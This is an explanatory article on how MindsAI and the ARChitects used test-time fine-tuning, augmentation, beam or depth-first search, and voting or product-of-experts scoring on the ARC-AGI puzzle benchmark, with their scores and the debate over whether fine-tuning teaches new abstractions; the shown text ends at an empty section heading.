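# Test-time fine-tuning on ARC-AGI: the methods, scores and claims of MindsAI and the ARChitects

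## The ARC puzzles and how MindsAI came to fine-tune on each one, 2019 to mid-2024

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC-AGI, is a benchmark of small coloured-grid puzzles that tests whether a program can work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. Two teams, MindsAI and the ARChitects, led the 2024 contest on it. Both relied on the unusual step of briefly retraining a language model on each puzzle's examples before answering it.

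The AI researcher François Chollet (2019) built the ARC benchmark around a definition of intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. On this view, skill alone is a poor measure of intelligence, because a developer can give a system a great deal of skill through built-in knowledge or training data. So every ARC puzzle has its own rule, and solving it should take little more than the knowledge humans start life with, such as the notions of an object or symmetry.

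A puzzle, or task, consists of a few demonstration pairs (an input grid with its correct output grid) and one or more test inputs whose outputs the solver must predict. Grids run from 1×1 to 30×30 cells, in ten colours. An answer counts only if every cell is right, and the solver has two guesses. Franzen, Disselhoff and Hartmann (2025), in *Product of Experts with LLMs*, the ARChitects' account of their method, count 400 training tasks, 400 public evaluation tasks and 100 unpublished ones, the private test set on which organisers score the contests. (KDnuggets' *Towards a Quantitative Measure of Intelligence* (2019) gave the private set as 200 tasks, and ARC Prize, which runs the current contest, lists a separate semi-private set of 100 from mid-2024.)

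A solver that uses induction infers an explicit rule, usually a program, and then runs it on the test input. One that uses transduction predicts the output grid directly. The early leaders used brute-force induction, searching through combinations of hand-written grid operations until one reproduced all the demonstration outputs. A solver of this type won the first contest, in 2020, where no deep-learning entry scored above 1%. Franzen and colleagues report a score of 39% for program search, but with three guesses per task, so it isn't comparable with the later private-set scores. *PotARCin* (2026) notes that reasoning models have since brought the original benchmark, ARC-AGI-1, close to saturation.

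### MindsAI's model and its training

MindsAI was the team of Jack Cole and Mohamed Osman, with Michael Hodel as a third member in the 2024 contest. *Don't Throw the Baby Out with the Bathwater* (Cole and Osman, 2025) is their fullest account of their work, and it starts from the view that ARC is closer to perception than to calculation. Even a handful of basic concepts allows a nearly infinite number of grid transformations, so Cole and Osman see little hope in searching through them. Deep learning does well on perceptual problems, and it produces skilled networks by pairing an untrained network with an optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the network's weights. Developers normally stop using the optimiser once the network is trained, but Cole and Osman kept using it at test time.

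The network was LongT5, an existing language model for long texts. Its encoder turns the whole input text into an internal representation, and its decoder generates the answer one token (a small piece of text) at a time. Cole and Osman write each grid row by row, one digit per cell, with a space between rows. A 3×3 grid that is empty except for a cell of colour 3 in the middle becomes 000 030 000. They put all the demonstration pairs and the test input into one text, with keywords to mark which grid is which, and the model generates the missing output in the same notation.

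They chose an encoder because of how it handles attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on other tokens when computing its representation of one token. Many language models mask attention so that each token can draw only on earlier ones. In an ARC task, this mask would keep the cells of an input grid from drawing on the output grid that follows, so the model would have to represent the input with no information about what the rule does to it. LongT5's encoder has no such mask, so every cell can draw on every other cell in the task from the start.

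Cole and Osman found that their model, LongT5, did substantially better than decoder-only models of similar size, which mask attention. They think the mask is the main reason, but they could not run the experiments that would separate its effect from that of the two-part architecture. Models with the mask can still do well, since the ARChitects later won the 2024 contest with a decoder-only model of eight billion parameters.

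MindsAI's solver is transductive, meaning that it writes the output grid directly and never writes a program to produce it. Cole and Osman concede that a program has one real advantage, which is that one can test it on the demonstration pairs. But a program must be syntactically valid and spell out every detail of a rule that a person could simply carry out. In their first trials, code did worse than direct output. The third-place contestant in 2024, ironbar, describes a similar experience in *Solution Summary*. After three weeks recreating 285 training tasks in Python, ironbar had a code-writing model that solved 5% of the evaluation tasks, all of them similar to tasks it had trained on.

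This evidence comes from small models on a contest budget, and it doesn't show that induction can't work. In June 2024 the AI safety group Redwood Research announced that it had scored about 50% on 100 public evaluation tasks. It had GPT-4o, a far larger model, write about 8,000 Python programs per task and kept those that fitted the demonstrations. Franzen and colleagues also cite an experiment that trained one network for each approach. Induction solved 38% of the tasks, transduction solved 43%, and the two together solved 56.75%, so they evidently solved partly different tasks.

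Before LongT5 met any test task, it went through a long course of training on ARC-like material and much else. Cole and Osman's data fall roughly into these groups:

- **Synthetic ARC tasks.** Programs composed grid operations at random and generated tasks from them. The model learned to predict the output grid and also the names of the operations behind it, which worked better than either target alone. Other generators produced cellular automata, patterns from mathematical equations, and damaged symmetrical pictures to repair.
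- **Variations on published tasks.** These included transformed copies of the public ARC tasks and, from early 2024, RE-ARC, Hodel's set of generators that produce fresh examples for each of the 400 training tasks.
- **String puzzles.** A hundred different operations on strings of symbols, laid out as few-example problems like ARC's.
- **Code and ordinary language tasks.** Programming exercises, reading comprehension, short stories, mathematics and science questions.

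Cole and Osman argue for including the last group because variety discourages memorising. A model that faces many kinds of problem has to get the answer from the context. They found that code helped ARC performance more than language tasks did. They suggest this is because continuing a program from the middle requires keeping track of variables and dependencies, while a half-finished paragraph is easier to continue from general knowledge. They give no separate scores for the parts of the mix, so it is unclear how much each one contributed.

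If a synthetic task leaves its rule ambiguous, the model can only get the answer right by learning the generator's tendencies during training, before test time. Cole and Osman therefore made their tasks overspecified, with more than enough information in the demonstrations to determine the rule.

All this training is in tension with Chollet's warning about bought skill, and the team debated whether their methods kept to the spirit of his measure, according to notes on the site VoiceRank from their June 2024 interview on the podcast *Machine Learning Street Talk*. Their answer, according to the site's notes on a later interview with Osman, is that the pre-trained network is a "meta-model" whose main asset is an ability to make sense of a new context, which fine-tuning then directs at one task.

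### Fine-tuning on a single task

Test-time fine-tuning (TTFT) means updating a model's weights on a task's demonstration pairs before predicting its answer. Each task has only a few pairs, and its test output is unknown, so MindsAI turned the demonstrations into many small practice tasks with known answers.

An invented example on 3×3 grids makes the procedure concrete. The rule is that each coloured cell fills its whole row. The task has three demonstration pairs:

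- 000 030 000 becomes 000 333 000
- 500 000 000 becomes 555 000 000
- 000 000 002 becomes 000 000 222

The test input is 070 000 004, and the correct output, which the solver doesn't have, is 777 000 444.

The first step is to hold out one demonstration pair, say the third. The other two pairs remain as demonstrations, and 000 000 002 becomes the test input of a new, smaller task. Its answer, 000 000 222, is known, so the model can train on it.

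Second, augment the new task, which means changing it in ways that keep its logic intact. Cole and Osman use three kinds of change: shuffling the colours, rotating or reflecting all the grids, and reordering the demonstrations. Suppose a quarter turn clockwise, with colours 3, 5 and 2 replaced by 8, 1 and 6, and the two demonstrations swapped. The practice task is now:

- 001 000 000 becomes 001 001 001
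- 000 080 000 becomes 080 080 080
- 000 000 600 becomes what? (The answer is 600 600 600.)

The rows are now columns, but a coloured cell still grows into a line across the grid. Even without changing colours, this task yields 48 practice tasks, from three choices of pair to hold out, eight rotations and reflections, and two orders for the remaining demonstrations. Some fill rows and others fill columns, so the model can't rely on its weights alone for the direction and has to infer it from the demonstrations each time.

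Third, MindsAI fine-tuned the model on these practice tasks for a short while, updating all of its weights. Some methods need fewer computing resources, such as LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Cole and Osman chose full updates for simplicity and reliability, but they say other methods might work just as well.

Finally, give the adapted model the real task, with all three demonstrations and the real test input, and let it predict.

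Fine-tuning had to be brief because Cole and Osman ran their private-set tests under a limit of two hours on a single P100 graphics card. For 100 tasks, that leaves 72 seconds each for fine-tuning and answering together. A version that ironbar rebuilt from MindsAI's interviews gives some idea of the number of updates. It used LoRA on a different small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and made about 300 updates per task, on one practice task at a time, producing 100 separately tuned models for each contest submission. Test-time fine-tuning took one of ironbar's models from 11 solved tasks to 33, which is good evidence that the gain doesn't depend on LongT5 or on MindsAI's private training data.

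Cole and Osman give two reasons why fine-tuning on each puzzle should help. The first is that it lets the solver escape a wrong initial "framing" of the puzzle. They describe a task with several coloured lines in which the answer is the colour of the line that crosses no other. A solver might start from the idea that the thinnest line matters, because the first few examples happen to fit. Once it has processed the grids with thickness in mind, it may have lost the information about crossings, and more thinking along the same lines won't recover it. It has to process the grids again under a better framing. Cole and Osman say the errors on held-out pairs supply the feedback for this, much as a person returns to the examples when a guess fails.

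This seems plausible, but fine-tuning can correct the thinnest-line idea only if at least one demonstration contradicts it. If the thinnest line is also the uncrossed one in every demonstration, both rules give the same answers on every practice task, so the errors can't show which rule is right. Which rule the model follows then depends on its earlier training.

The other reason is precision. A model may have the right transformation and still get a cell or two wrong, which is a complete failure under exact-match scoring. Cole and Osman suspect that these errors come from limited depth or capacity, which keeps the network from carrying out the whole transformation cleanly in one pass. Fine-tuning on the task specialises the network for that transformation until every cell is correct.

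Fine-tuning could raise the score by helping the model find the rule, as the first reason holds, or by helping it execute a rule it already had, as the second holds. A higher score alone therefore doesn't show which reason is right.

### Beam search and voting

MindsAI added two more techniques at the prediction stage. The first was beam search, a standard method of generating text. The decoder writes the grid one token at a time, and beam search carries several partial answers forward, dropping those whose overall probability falls behind the others. Taking only the most likely token at each step is simpler, but a single wrong token then makes the whole grid wrong.

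Suppose that in the invented task the model gives the first cell a 55% chance of being 0 and a 45% chance of being 7. The simple policy writes 0, but the best completion after a 0 has a probability of only 30%, so the whole grid has a probability of about 17%. The best completion after a 7 has a probability of 90%, for a total of about 41%. A beam that kept both options would end with the correct grid. Cole and Osman think ARC is especially well suited to beam search because each task has exactly one right answer and a model's probabilities tend to fall as it continues after a mistake.

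The second technique is AIRV, which stands for "augment, inference, reverse-augmentation and vote". The solver makes several rotated or reflected copies of the whole task, predicts an output for each, turns every prediction back to the original orientation and counts which grid comes up most often. For the invented task, four copies might give these results:

| Copy of the task | Test input in that copy | Predicted output | Prediction turned back |
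| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged | 070 000 004 | 777 000 444 | 777 000 444 |
| Quarter turn clockwise | 000 007 400 | 407 407 407 | 777 000 444 |
| Half turn | 400 000 070 | 444 000 770 | 077 000 444 |
| Left-right mirror | 070 000 400 | 777 000 440 | 777 000 044 |

The last two predictions each miss one cell, but in different places, so each gets one vote. The correct grid gets two votes and becomes the first guess, and one of the others becomes the second. Voting doesn't work with beam search alone, because the candidates it returns are all different. AIRV can produce the same grid several times, and Cole and Osman treat that repetition as a sign of correctness because only one of the many possible grids is correct.

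They add that the model must already be reasonably competent. Voting removes scattered errors like those in the table, but if the model misreads the rule the same way in every copy, the wrong answer wins the vote.

### Credit for the idea, and the scores to mid-2024

Yu Sun and colleagues had already introduced test-time training, which updates a model at test time, for image recognition in 2020. Their test images had no labels, so before classifying each one they trained the model on a substitute exercise, such as predicting how far the image had been rotated. The method suits ARC better, since each task comes with solved examples of the same problem.

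Franzen and colleagues credit Sun's group with the general method and Cole with first suggesting it for ARC, citing an interview Cole gave to Lab42, the organiser of the earlier ARCathon contests. Franzen's team competed with MindsAI for the 2024 lead, so its credit to Cole is fairly strong support for Cole and Osman's own claim to priority. Cole and Osman date their first public account of the method to 2023, when Lab42 published their article *Dataset-Induced Meta-Learning (and Other Tricks)*. In the June 2024 interview, the team was still calling the technique "active inference".

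An early version of the approach won the 2023 ARCathon. By June 2024, according to VoiceRank, MindsAI held the official record of 33% on the private test set and had scored 54% on the full public evaluation set. Cole and Osman describe the private tasks as harder than the public evaluation ones. They also warn that published tasks may be in language models' training data. Either could account for part of the 21-point gap, which is a good reason to distrust comparisons across the two sets. For example, Redwood Research's 50% came from public tasks, so the fair comparison was with MindsAI's 54%, not the 33% that made it look like a large advance.

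MindsAI's score on the private set rose quickly after the ARC Prize 2024 contest opened that month. Eleven days later, ARC Prize's *Community Newsletter 1* (2024) announced a new MindsAI record of 39%. By the start of the sixth week the team had reached 41%, the first score above 40% on that set. ARC Prize's *Community Newsletter 3* reported at the same time that only six teams had beaten the open-source templates, which anyone could submit.

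## The ARC Prize 2024 contest and the ARChitects' winning method

ARC Prize 2024 ran on Kaggle from 11 June to 10 November. *ARC Prize 2024*, the organisers' technical report (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025), gives totals of 1,430 teams and 17,789 entries. Each entry had 12 hours to answer the 100 tasks of the private test set, on either one P100 graphics card or two T4 cards. The ARChitects used the T4s. Entries had no internet access, which ruled out commercial models such as GPT-4o, and a run used about $10 worth of computing. The grand prize of $600,000 was for the first team to reach 85%, and no team came close.

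MindsAI still led on 2 August with 43%, according to ARC Prize's *Community Newsletter 5* (2024), and it finished first with 55.5%. But only teams that published their code could win a prize, and MindsAI chose not to publish its code. The $25,000 first prize therefore went to the ARChitects, who had come second on the leaderboard with 53.5%. In its announcement of the winners, ARC Prize (2024) conceded that prizes for open-sourcing don't quite suit well-funded research startups, and gave MindsAI as the example.

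A gap of two tasks in 100 is too small to show that MindsAI had a better method than the ARChitects. The lead both teams had over the rest of the field is more informative. Ironbar and a contestant called alijs both scored 40%, alijs with brute-force program search. A separate leaderboard allowed internet access and up to $10,000 of model use per entry, and its best score was 53.6%, though this was on the semi-private set. So two teams using small models and test-time fine-tuning did about as well as entrants with roughly a thousand times their computing budget.

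The private set also has weaknesses. ARC Prize notes that the 2020 entrants, who all used some form of brute-force search, had together solved 49% of it. Contestants had also made around 10,000 submissions against the same 100 tasks since 2019, which creates some risk of overfitting. A score in the fifties therefore doesn't by itself show that fine-tuning solved tasks that search couldn't.

### MindsAI's 58%

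Cole and Osman give MindsAI's best private-set score as 58%, while the organisers' winners' announcement and technical report both give 55.5%. Cole and Osman credit the higher score to a version with "more optimizations and extended ARC training", but they give no date or details of the run and cite only the ARC Prize website. The day after the contest closed, ARC Prize ruled out late submissions in *2024 Code Submissions Closed* (2024) and said that the private set would be unavailable until the next contest.

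MindsAI's 58% may have come from an entry submitted before the deadline that Kaggle finished scoring afterwards. The ARChitects had such an entry, which scored 56.5% and never reached the leaderboard. If so, 58% is a real private-set score, but Cole and Osman don't say it came from a late-scored entry, and MindsAI's official score remains 55.5%.

It's also hard to say what produced the 55.5%. Cole and Osman break down results by component only up to 39%, which was under their two-hour limit, so the contest's longer limit may explain part of the rise. The base model is also uncertain, because Chollet and colleagues describe MindsAI's entry as a Salesforce model of the T5 family, while Cole and Osman describe LongT5.

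### The contest entry and the ICML version

The ARChitects described two versions of their method, and the differences affect how to interpret their scores. *The LLM ARChitect*, by Franzen, Disselhoff and Hartmann, covers the entry that won the contest. *Product of Experts*, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, covers a cleaner version that they tested on public tasks.

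The team trained its contest model beforehand on RE-ARC, all 400 public evaluation tasks and ConceptARC, a set of 176 similar puzzles by other researchers. For the 56.5% run, it added 200,000 tasks written by language models. At test time, the entry split the hidden tasks evenly between two graphics cards and fine-tuned a separate model on all the demonstrations in each half. This took an estimated five hours and 20 minutes. The team also tried an additional run for each task, which raised the score slightly but took too long, so the team left it out.

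The winning model's score of 53.5% is good evidence that training on the test tasks' demonstrations helps. But because the model adapted to about fifty puzzles at once, the score is only indirect evidence about what a model can learn from a single puzzle.

The ICML version does fine-tune separately on each task. The only earlier training data it keeps is RE-ARC, which adds new examples but no new rules. Franzen and colleagues wanted to minimise "conceptual leakage", where a training set happens to contain the same type of problem as a test task and makes that task much easier than its designers intended. In 2024 they had trained on 300 public evaluation tasks and solved 72.5 of the other 100, and they acknowledged that leakage might have inflated this score.

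### Training on 64 tokens

The ARChitects' main model is NeMo-Minitron-8B, an open-weight language model with eight billion parameters from Nvidia. Its vocabulary of more than 120,000 tokens suits ordinary text but not grids. Standard tokenisers often merge two or three neighbouring digits into one token, so the tokens in a row may not line up with its cells.

Franzen and colleagues cut the vocabulary to 64 tokens. Ten are digits for the colours, one is a line break that ends each row, two are the letters I and O, which mark input and output grids, and three are control tokens. The other 48 are letters that carry no information about the puzzle. The team puts them at the start of every task because this slightly improves the results. The model may be learning to use those positions as extra working space.

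Initial fine-tuning took 98 hours on one H100, a data-centre graphics card. The team used LoRA here too, with a rank of 256 (the rank sets the size of the added matrices), and augmented the RE-ARC tasks in the same ways MindsAI did.

At test time, each task gets its own LoRA run of 64 training steps at rank 32, which takes about 51 seconds on an RTX 4090, a consumer card. Every run starts from the same initially fine-tuned model, so nothing carries over from one task to the next. Varying the training settings made little difference.

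MindsAI built its practice tasks by holding out one demonstration pair at a time. A decoder-only model doesn't need this step, because it predicts each token from the earlier ones alone. Given one text with three demonstration pairs, it can practice predicting the second output from the first pair and the second input, then the third output from everything before it. Reordering the pairs changes which outputs the model predicts with the most examples before them. The ARChitects compute the training error on output grids only, so the model doesn't have to learn to predict inputs.

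### Searching for every likely answer

After fine-tuning, the solver needs a set of candidate answers, but taking the most likely token at each step yields only one. Random sampling gives more variety but wastes computation on repeats. Ten samples also have about a one-in-three chance of missing an answer with a probability of 10%.

The ARChitects instead look for every answer whose probability is above a threshold, usually 9%. Their depth-first search builds one possible answer token by token and multiplies the tokens' probabilities. Each extra token can only lower the product, so once a partial answer falls below the threshold, the search drops it, returns to the last point with an untried option and continues from there.

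In the beam-search example from the row-filling puzzle, the correct grid had a probability of about 41%, and the most probable grid with a wrong first cell had a probability of about 17%. A threshold of 9% would return both grids, while 20% would return only the correct one.

The solver runs this search on 16 augmented copies, or views, of the task. Each of the eight rotations and reflections is used twice, with different colours and a different order of examples. The solver then reverses these changes in the candidate answers and merges duplicates. On the 400 public evaluation tasks, Franzen and colleagues got an average of 9.3 candidates per task, and the correct answer was among them 76.0% of the time.

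Beam search with four beams found slightly more correct answers, 79.0%, but led to the same final score. It used 14.0 GB of memory, compared with 7.3 GB, and took about 38 hours, compared with nine and a half. The time comparison isn't entirely fair, because the software library that sped up the other experiments doesn't support beam search.

Searching much harder, with a threshold of 0.5%, raised the final score only from 71.6% to 71.8%. The correct answer was now among the candidates for 83.5% of tasks, but there were about 85 candidates per task, and the bottleneck was choosing between them.

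### Choosing by product of experts

To choose its two guesses, the solver goes back to the same language model, but now to score answers instead of writing them. It translates each candidate into every one of 16 new random views, computes how probable the model finds it there, and multiplies the results:

$$\text{score}(s) = \prod_{j=1}^{m} \hat{P}(\phi_j(s) \mid \phi_j(p))$$

Here $p$ is the task, $s$ a candidate answer, $\phi_j$ the $j$-th of $m$ augmentations, and $\hat{P}$ the model's probability. Each view acts as an "expert", although all of them use the same model.

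A language model can give the same answer different probabilities in different views, which a perfect solver would not do. This is partly because the model writes a grid in a fixed order and must choose early cells before working out later ones. Rotating the grid changes which cells come first. Franzen and colleagues give the example of a misplaced line that barely lowers a candidate's probability in a transposed view but clearly lowers it after a half turn.

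An invented example with two views shows why the way of combining probabilities matters. Suppose B is the correct answer:

| Candidate | View 1 | View 2 | Maximum | Average | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.46 | 0.018 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.06 |

The maximum and the average both pick A, because one very confident view outweighs the other. The product picks B. It punishes A heavily for being almost impossible in the second view, while B is at least possible in both. (With two guesses the solver could submit both, so the choice matters only when there are more candidates.)

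Franzen and colleagues support the method with a theorem they take from Geoffrey Hinton's work on products of experts. The theorem measures error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when a model's probabilities match the true ones and grows as they move apart. If a task has exactly one correct answer, the divergence is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives that answer.

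To turn the scores into proper probabilities, take the $m$-th root of each product, which doesn't change the ranking, and divide by $Z$, the sum of these roots over all possible answers. Call the result $\overline{P}$ and the true distribution $P$. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, \overline{P}) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, \hat{P}_j) + \log Z$$

The first term on the right is the average error of the individual views. It appears because the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the $m$-th root turns that sum into an average. The other term, $\log Z$, comes from dividing by $Z$.

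The theorem holds because $\log Z$ is never positive. The $m$-th root of a product is a geometric mean, which is never larger than the ordinary average of the same numbers. The ordinary averages of the views' probabilities, summed over every possible answer, come to at most 1. The geometric means therefore also sum to at most 1, so $Z$ is at most 1 and $\log Z$ is at most 0. This means the combined error is at most the average error of the views, and it is strictly smaller whenever the views disagree.

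In the example, the square roots of the two products are about 0.134 and 0.245. The first view gives every other answer zero probability, so $Z$ is the sum of these two, 0.379. The combined probability of B is 0.245 / 0.379, or about 65%. In natural logarithms, the two views have errors of 2.30 and 0.51, which average 1.41. Adding $\log Z$, which is −0.97, gives a combined error of 0.44, lower than either view's error.

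The theorem guarantees neither this nor the right choice. If A were the correct answer, the combined error would be 1.04, well below the views' average of 2.01, but the product would rank the wrong answer first. So the theorem is a reason to expect better probabilities on average, but only experiments can show whether the choices are better too.

The product performed best in these experiments. With the same candidates from the 9% search, Franzen and colleagues solved 71.6% of the public evaluation tasks by multiplying across views, 68.8% by taking the minimum, 66.6% by averaging and 63.5% by taking the maximum. The candidates included the correct answer for 76.0% of tasks, and multiplying selected it in about 94% of those.

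### How much each step adds

Franzen and colleagues also added the parts of their method one at a time. All these scores are for two guesses on the 400 public evaluation tasks, so they aren't comparable with the contest's private scores:

| Version | NeMo-Minitron, 8 billion parameters | Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After initial fine-tuning only | 18.3% | 14.9% |
| Plus test-time fine-tuning | 44.5% | 40.9% |
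| Plus one answer from each of 16 augmented views | 62.5% | 52.9% |
| Plus product of experts | 67.6% | 59.5% |
| Plus depth-first search | 71.6% | 61.4% |

For the larger model, test-time fine-tuning adds 26.2 points and the later steps add another 27.1, so fine-tuning accounts for only about half of the gain. Most of the later gain comes from asking the model for answers in 16 views and keeping the two most probable, which is much simpler than either of the last two steps. For the smaller model, fine-tuning adds 26.0 points and the later steps add 20.5.

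The table doesn't include a version with all the later steps but no test-time fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how much those steps depend on fine-tuning. Cole and Osman ran a similar test on the private set. Their fully trained LongT5 scored 5% on its own, 13% with AIRV and beam search, and 39% with test-time fine-tuning as well. AIRV and beam search thus added only eight points without fine-tuning. The two teams' models, test sets and voting rules differ, but this result fits Cole and Osman's point that voting needs a reasonably competent model. Much of the ARChitects' gain from the later steps may have depended on fine-tuning first.

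The full ICML method took just under 21 hours for the 400 tasks, or about three minutes each. With the graphics card rented at 36 cents an hour, each task cost roughly 2 cents, not counting the initial training. Franzen and colleagues compare this with OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which had scored 82.8% on the same public set at about $17 a task.

With the same settings, the ARChitects' method also solved 73.3% of ConceptARC, another puzzle set, which this version hadn't trained on. This is decent evidence that they hadn't simply tuned the settings to the public evaluation set, though ConceptARC's puzzles have the same format and similar difficulty.

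The other test was Sudoku, without test-time fine-tuning because the rules are the same in every puzzle. The team trained its ARC-trained Llama model further on 128,000 Sudokus, and it solved 53% of 1,000 new ones with a single guess each. Whenever the search produced the correct grid, the product-of-experts scoring selected it. Franzen and colleagues contrast the 53% with solve rates below 3% for leading language models on comparable benchmarks, but those models hadn't been trained on 128,000 Sudokus for the task. The result is evidence only that the search and scoring work outside ARC.

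### The two teams' choices compared

| | MindsAI | ARChitects, contest entry | ARChitects, ICML version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model type | Encoder-decoder (LongT5) | Decoder-only (NeMo-Minitron-8B) | Decoder-only (NeMo-Minitron-8B) |
| Updates at test time | All weights, for each task | LoRA, for half the test set at once | LoRA, for each task |
| Earlier ARC-like training data | Synthetic tasks, public ARC tasks, RE-ARC, ConceptARC | RE-ARC, public evaluation set, ConceptARC | RE-ARC only |
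| Other training data | Code, language, mathematics and science | None added | None added |
| Search | Beam search | Depth-first search | Depth-first search |
| Selection | Vote across views (AIRV) | Product of experts | Product of experts |
| Official private-set score | 55.5% | 53.5% | None |

AIRV and the product of experts both assume that a correct answer should stay correct when the task is shown in a different view. AIRV counts how often the model writes the same grid, so a slightly wrong grid in one view adds nothing to the correct answer's count. The product of experts raises the correct answer's score in every view where the model gives it a reasonably high probability, even if the model would have written a different grid there. This requires another round of computation for each candidate, which is one reason the ARChitects wanted a search that returns few candidates.

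The teams' private-set scores were almost equal despite their different architectures, update methods and selection rules, so none of those choices seems to have been decisive. Cole and Osman had chosen an encoder to avoid masked attention, while the ARChitects kept the mask and partly compensated for it by changing the order in which the model processed the grids. For their contest entries, both teams trained their models extensively on ARC-like puzzles, trained them further on the test tasks' demonstrations, and used predictions from several views.

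## Does fine-tuning on one puzzle teach a new abstraction? Claims and tests, 2024 to 2026

Test-time fine-tuning tripled MindsAI's private-set score and more than doubled the ARChitects' score on public tasks. But these gains don't show whether the model learns something new in its minute or so of training on a puzzle or just makes better use of abilities it already had. The difference matters because Chollet meant ARC to measure skill acquisition.

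The most modest possibility is elicitation, in which the model has already learned the rule and fine-tuning gets it to apply that rule to the new puzzle. For example, a model trained on many row-filling puzzles might still get a new one wrong until it is fine-tuned. In recombination, the model can already do each step but has never combined them. For example, it can fill rows and mirror a grid, and fine-tuning gets it to do one after the other. The strongest possibility is acquisition, in which the model starts with no concept of, say, something spreading across a grid and forms one from three or four demonstrations.

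To tell elicitation, recombination and acquisition apart, an experimenter has to know what the model trained on. If fine-tuning helps only when the training data contained the rule, it is eliciting that rule. If it still helps when the data contained the parts of the rule but not their combination, it is recombining them. To count as acquisition, fine-tuning would have to help even when the data lacked one of the parts. An abstraction should also be reusable, so a model that has acquired one should do better on other puzzles that need it.

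Contest scores can't settle whether fine-tuning on one puzzle teaches a new abstraction, because outsiders don't know the private tasks or everything in a language model's original training data. Chollet and colleagues also designed the public training tasks to expose solvers to all the basic knowledge that the other tasks require. A solver trained on them should rarely need to learn a basic concept at test time, so even a perfect score would mostly be evidence that it can recombine concepts it already knew.

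### What the teams and Chollet say

Cole and Osman make the stronger claim that the optimiser creates abstractions in ordinary training, so running it at test time can create the "novel abstractions" that private tasks need. Osman emphasised the network's flexibility again in the podcast interview *Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) and said it was important to give the network raw data. He complains that a frozen image encoder fixes one representation of a grid before it receives the question.

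The weak point of this argument is the amount of data. Ordinary training learns abstractions from an enormous number of examples, while an ARC task provides a handful of pairs and altered copies of them. The optimiser's success with so many examples doesn't show that it can learn an abstraction from so few.

Franzen and colleagues are more modest. They think that models "often possess the latent capacities needed to tackle ARC-AGI", and that the hard part is creating conditions in which models express them reliably. They base this on other researchers' findings that many apparent reasoning failures come from implementation details or poor data representation. Their view is close to the idea that fine-tuning elicits abilities a model already has, and it fits their own results, since much of their gain came from better tokens, search and scoring. It doesn't flatly contradict MindsAI's claim,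 though, because the latent capacities could include the ability to recombine rules.

After debating the spirit of Chollet's test in June 2024, MindsAI's members came away thinking that their approach was promising and would adapt to similar problems. That month, in *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel asked Chollet about Cole's results. Chollet said that test-time fine-tuning was the step that unlocked the performance, and that most uses of language models lack it because the model stays frozen.

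Chollet objected to the earlier training on millions of generated ARC tasks. He argued that a five-year-old does well without having seen any, and that with enough generated tasks, some will overlap with the test set. He wanted to see a model reach 80% without any training designed to anticipate the test.

The ARChitects' later version is the best available evidence against this objection. It added no rules beyond those of the public training tasks, and fine-tuning still gained 26 points. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the base model's original training data may have included the public evaluation tasks.

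### MindsAI's own results

Cole and Osman tested three sizes of LongT5 on the private set, but trained only the middle one on all their data:

| LongT5 model | Share of training data | No test-time method | AIRV only | TTFT and AIRV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small | About 10% | 0% | 5% | 12% |
| Base | All | 5% | 13% | 39% |
| Large | About 10% | 10% | 18% | 26% |

MindsAI reports that AIRV boosted the base model's score by "260%" and that fine-tuning boosted it by a further "300%". These percentages are ratios of the new score to the old one. The score rose from 5 to 13 with AIRV and then to 39 with fine-tuning, which are increases of 160% and 200%. The first ratio is also fragile, because it would have been about 2.2 instead of 2.6 if the base model had solved one more task at the start.

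Fine-tuning added 26 points to the base model's score but only 7 to the small model's and 8 to the large model's. The large model scored higher than the base model before fine-tuning but 13 points lower afterward. Cole and Osman attribute this to the base model's heavier training.

Cole and Osman are probably right, but the base model in the comparison differs from the others in both size and training. Size alone probably doesn't explain the result, since the small and large models gained about the same. Cole and Osman point out that the large model's slow fine-tuning can't fully explain the results either, because the small model also gained little. But the two models may have had different obstacles, with the small one too weak to benefit much and the large one too slow to fine-tune within the time limit. A base model trained on 10% of the data would have separated the effects of size and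 training.

Cole and Osman think heavier training makes fine-tuning more effective because it teaches the model that each example pairs an input with an output, that simple rules are more likely, and that a rule must hold in every example. They cite research suggesting that longer training moves useful features into a network's earlier layers. They hypothesize that these basics of ARC settle there, leaving more room for new features to emerge during fine-tuning.

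They report no measurements of the layers to support this. Freezing the early layers during fine-tuning could test it. If the hypothesis is right, this should reduce a heavily trained model's performance only slightly.

The rival explanation is that more training covers more rules, so more of the private tasks resemble ones the model has practised. Cole and Osman deny that training merely gives the model solutions to memorise. But their experiment varied the amount of training without controlling which rules it contained, so the results fit both explanations.

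### Why a few updates can help

A standard approximation helps explain why earlier training matters so much. Let $\theta$ be the model's weights, $L_{\text{practice}}$ its error on a practice task and $L_{\text{test}}$ its error on the real test grid. One small update of size $\eta$ on the practice task gives new weights $\theta'$, and

$$L_{\text{test}}(\theta') \approx L_{\text{test}}(\theta) - \eta\,\nabla L_{\text{test}}(\theta)\cdot\nabla L_{\text{practice}}(\theta)$$

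The gradients ($\nabla$) give the direction in which each error rises fastest. Their inner product is positive when the practice task and the real one require similar changes to the weights, so practice on one reduces the error on the other. Whether this happens depends on what the model has already learned. If it represents rows similarly in every grid, correcting a mistake about rows in one grid will carry over to the next.

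Earlier training can therefore make fine-tuning effective whether it taught the model the whole rule or only useful parts. The approximation covers only one small step. The model's features can change over dozens or hundreds of steps, so the approximation doesn't rule out the model learning a new abstraction during fine-tuning.

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (Akyürek, Damani and colleagues, 2024) traces the method back to "local learning", an idea from the early 1990s in which a model adjusts itself to each test case or small cluster of cases. This can help even if the model learns no new concept, because a model with only one puzzle to solve doesn't have to compromise between thousands. Cole and Osman make a similar point about precision. The paper also cites later work on language models by Hardt and Sun, who fine-tuned on stored texts similar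 to the input, and by Hübotter and colleagues, who improved the selection of such texts.

### Ouellette's controlled experiment

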